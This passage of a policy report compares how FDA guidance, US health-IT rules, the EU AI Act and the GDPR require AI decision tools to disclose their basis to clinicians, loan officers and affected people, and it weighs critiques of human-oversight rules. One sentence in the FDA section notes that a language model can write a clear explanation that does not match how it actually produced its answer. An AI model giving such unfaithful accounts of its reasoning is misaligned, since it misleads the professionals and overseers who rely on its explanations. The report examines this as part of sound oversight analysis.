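1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
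2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion makes disclosure a condition of the exemption. A developer who can't explain a product may still sell it as a device. A good explanation isn't enough to qualify for the exemption, though. A program that reads scans and suggests a biopsy fails the first criterion, however well the developer explains it.

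The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets these criteria. It is non-binding guidance, issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers give the clinician:

- the product's purpose and the users and patients it is meant for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be;
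- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies that tested it;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

One example in the guidance is a program that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The oncologist should see how the program selected the studies, the full reports, and a short summary of each study's strength, such as its number of patients and whether it assigned treatments at random. The program should also identify the studies that best match the patient and explain the basis for the ranking. These disclosures resemble the source descriptors that US intelligence analysts write. An oncologist could use them to reject a drug supported only by a small study of much younger patients.

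The FDA also considers whether the clinician has time to use the information. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion, because people rely more on automated suggestions when they don't have time to consider other information. For example, a program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device.

The guidance is weaker on alternatives. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that lists options, and software that gives one specific directive fails it. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may therefore recommend a single antibiotic, and the doctor can't tell whether there was no reasonable alternative or the program left one out.

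A bigger weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to do. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it doesn't ask them to measure how many bad recommendations clinicians reject. It also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. If a program matches patients to a published guideline, the developer can get this explanation from the code. But a language model can write an equally clear explanation that doesn't match how it produced its answer, and the guidance doesn't recommend a counterfactual test that would reveal the mismatch.

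### Source attributes in health records

A second US rule, HTI-1, applied to AI tools supplied with electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies these systems, gave developers until 31 December 2024 to provide a list of "source attributes" for each decision-support tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the list included the tool's developer and funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it used demographic data.

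The funding source is an unusual item because it can reveal an interest that would never appear in the tool's reasons. This disclosure would let a doctor find out if a drug company had paid for a tool that recommends drugs, but it would not show whether the money had affected a particular recommendation.

ONC has probably removed these requirements, or soon will. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes them as still in effect in January 2026. But ONC's page on the proposed HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, announced a plan to "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card. Under the proposal, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would have taken effect on the same day as the final rule. ONC has since issued the final rule, which its *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes as removing and revising requirements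 to reduce developers' costs. A final rule can differ from its proposal, so a hospital that relies on the source attributes should check the final text and its effective date.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC justified the removal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That may be fair for individual approvals, because the attributes describe a tool in general, and Wang's participants made no better decisions when they knew only an AI's overall accuracy. Developers could also put the list behind a link, where many clinicians would never see it. But a hospital choosing between two tools could still use the list to find out that one was trained on data from very different patients, and withdrawing it takes that information away from the buyer as well as the approver.

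### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main disclosure duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including many systems for credit scoring, recruitment and deciding on public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or parts of such products.

Article 13 covers what the provider (the company that develops the system) must tell the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The current text, the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions for use to give the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and the data used to train and test it. This information describes the system as a whole, so a loan officer could read all of this and still not know why the system rejected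 a particular applicant.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They describe what the overseer should be able to do, but not what the screen must show. A lender could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a training course, a standing warning or a record of past errors in similar cases, although the experiments suggest that these work very differently.

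For one use, the Act goes further. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would reject 60% of false matches and 4.4% of true ones. If the two work independently, at least one of them will reject

1 − (1 − 0.60)² = 84% of false matches and 1 − (1 − 0.044)² ≈ 9% of true ones.

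Two reviewers have a joint sensitivity, d′, of about 2.35, compared with 1.95 for one. The word "separately" matters a great deal, because nothing improves if the second reviewer copies the first. Law enforcement and border agencies are exempt from the two-reviewer requirement where it is disproportionate under the law.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The Act's general date of application stayed at 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Providers and deployers already have to support their staff's AI literacy,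 which is a much vaguer duty.

Some approvers will wait longer for the required information. If a provider first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, lenders can keep buying and using it after December without the new duties applying, unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

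### What the affected person can demand

A rejected borrower and the loan officer need different information. The officer needs to know, before deciding, whether the recommendation is sound. The borrower learns of the decision afterwards and needs to know whether and how to contest it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

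In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

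This is closer to what the report's experiments suggest an approver needs than anything in Article 13 or 14. "Actually applied" comes close to requiring faithfulness, since plausible reasons composed afterwards wouldn't qualify. The Court's suggestion about changed data is a counterfactual test. For example, a lender might write, "With your previous postcode, the system would have approved this loan." But the right covers personal data, so it wouldn't reveal the order of two files or a commission.

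The right also depends on how much the approver does. If a loan officer actually makes the decision, it isn't solely automated, and the borrower can lose the right to this explanation. A lender might therefore be tempted to add an officer who approves everything. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court made this harder by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". None of this specifies what the lender must show the officer.

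Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap for borrowers, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The consumer organisation BEUC wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR's.

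It's unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Its effective date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the postponement didn't change that. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A borrower could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act but not this right.

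### How much of the basis do the rules cover?

The table compares the rules with the kinds of information an approver might need. "Partly" means that a rule covers something related, often for the system as a whole.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Sources | Confidence | Assumptions | Alternatives | Hidden considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Clinician | Yes, including the strength of studies | Partly: test results and missing data | Partly: intended patients and required data | Partly: usually a list of options | No test for them |
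| Source attributes (probably withdrawn) | Clinician | Partly: training data and citations | Partly: general performance | Partly: out-of-scope uses | No | Partly: funding and use of demographic data |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | Deployer | Partly: data sets, where appropriate | Partly: general accuracy | Partly: conditions that reduce accuracy | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Approver | Not specified | Partly: the system's limits | Not specified | Not specified | Partly: unexpected behaviour |
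| GDPR, Article 15 | Affected person | Partly: personal data used | No | No | Partly: what would have changed the result | Partly: only those involving personal data |
| AI Act, Article 86 (date disputed) | Affected person | Partly: main elements of the decision | No | No | No | Partly: the AI's role |

No rule in the table requires a likelihood for each recommendation, let alone the separate statements of likelihood and confidence that ICD 203 requires. None explicitly requires the linchpin assumption. An organisation can comply with most of them by writing one good document about its system. This takes far less work than testing individual recommendations, but it gives the approver little help in telling one recommendation from another.

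The lender could close part of this gap with little extra work. If it has to be able to tell a borrower which changes would have reversed the decision, it could show the loan officer the same information before the officer decides.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on government use of algorithms, thinks such improvements wouldn't solve the main problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require the oversight to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official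 who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, it and its supplier can blame that official.

Poland's employment service partly fits this description, because its advisers were allowed to override the algorithm but often had little chance to. Much of the experimental evidence also supports Green's first claim. For instance, Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

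But "can't" is too strong in general. People who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment blocked most of the unwanted ones, and a record of similar cases helped Wang's participants. Sterz and colleagues also think effective oversight is possible, but only under demanding conditions. On that view, if oversight fails, the organisation hasn't met those conditions. Green can accept this and still object that few policies require anyone to prove that they have been met.

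Another reply is that a person can be involved for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, distinguishes several roles, including correcting mistakes, giving the affected person a dignified hearing, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. A benefits officer who rarely spots a wrong calculation might still be valuable to a claimant who wants someone to listen. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want and design the whole system around it. The distinction answers the charge that human involvement is useless, but it strengthens Green's second claim where an agency presents an officer as a check on errors and the officer really serves another purpose.

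Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process. Johann Laux takes a related approach in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), arguing that institutions should plan for overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives, and should hold them accountable too.

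Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, for example when an agency has tested its reviewers with only ten planted errors. The agency can go ahead if critics have to prove that the oversight fails, but it needs a larger test first if it has to prove that the oversight works.

Current laws leave much of the initial assessment to the companies themselves. Under the EU AI Act, providers will have to show that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, but in most Annex III areas they will assess this themselves, with independent bodies involved mainly for biometric systems. In the US, the developer first decides whether its software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA may later disagree.

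If proof is required, a small town might be unable to afford a test with hundreds of planted errors and could lose a useful system as a result. Towns that use the same system could share a test, but differences in workload and training might make the results unreliable for some of them.

A rule that tests only the reviewers could also backfire, because an agency that can't show that its reviewers catch errors might remove them and let the system decide alone. Green's proposal guards against this by requiring the agency to justify the system as well. If the reviewers fail their test, the agency must show that the system is good enough without them or stop using it.
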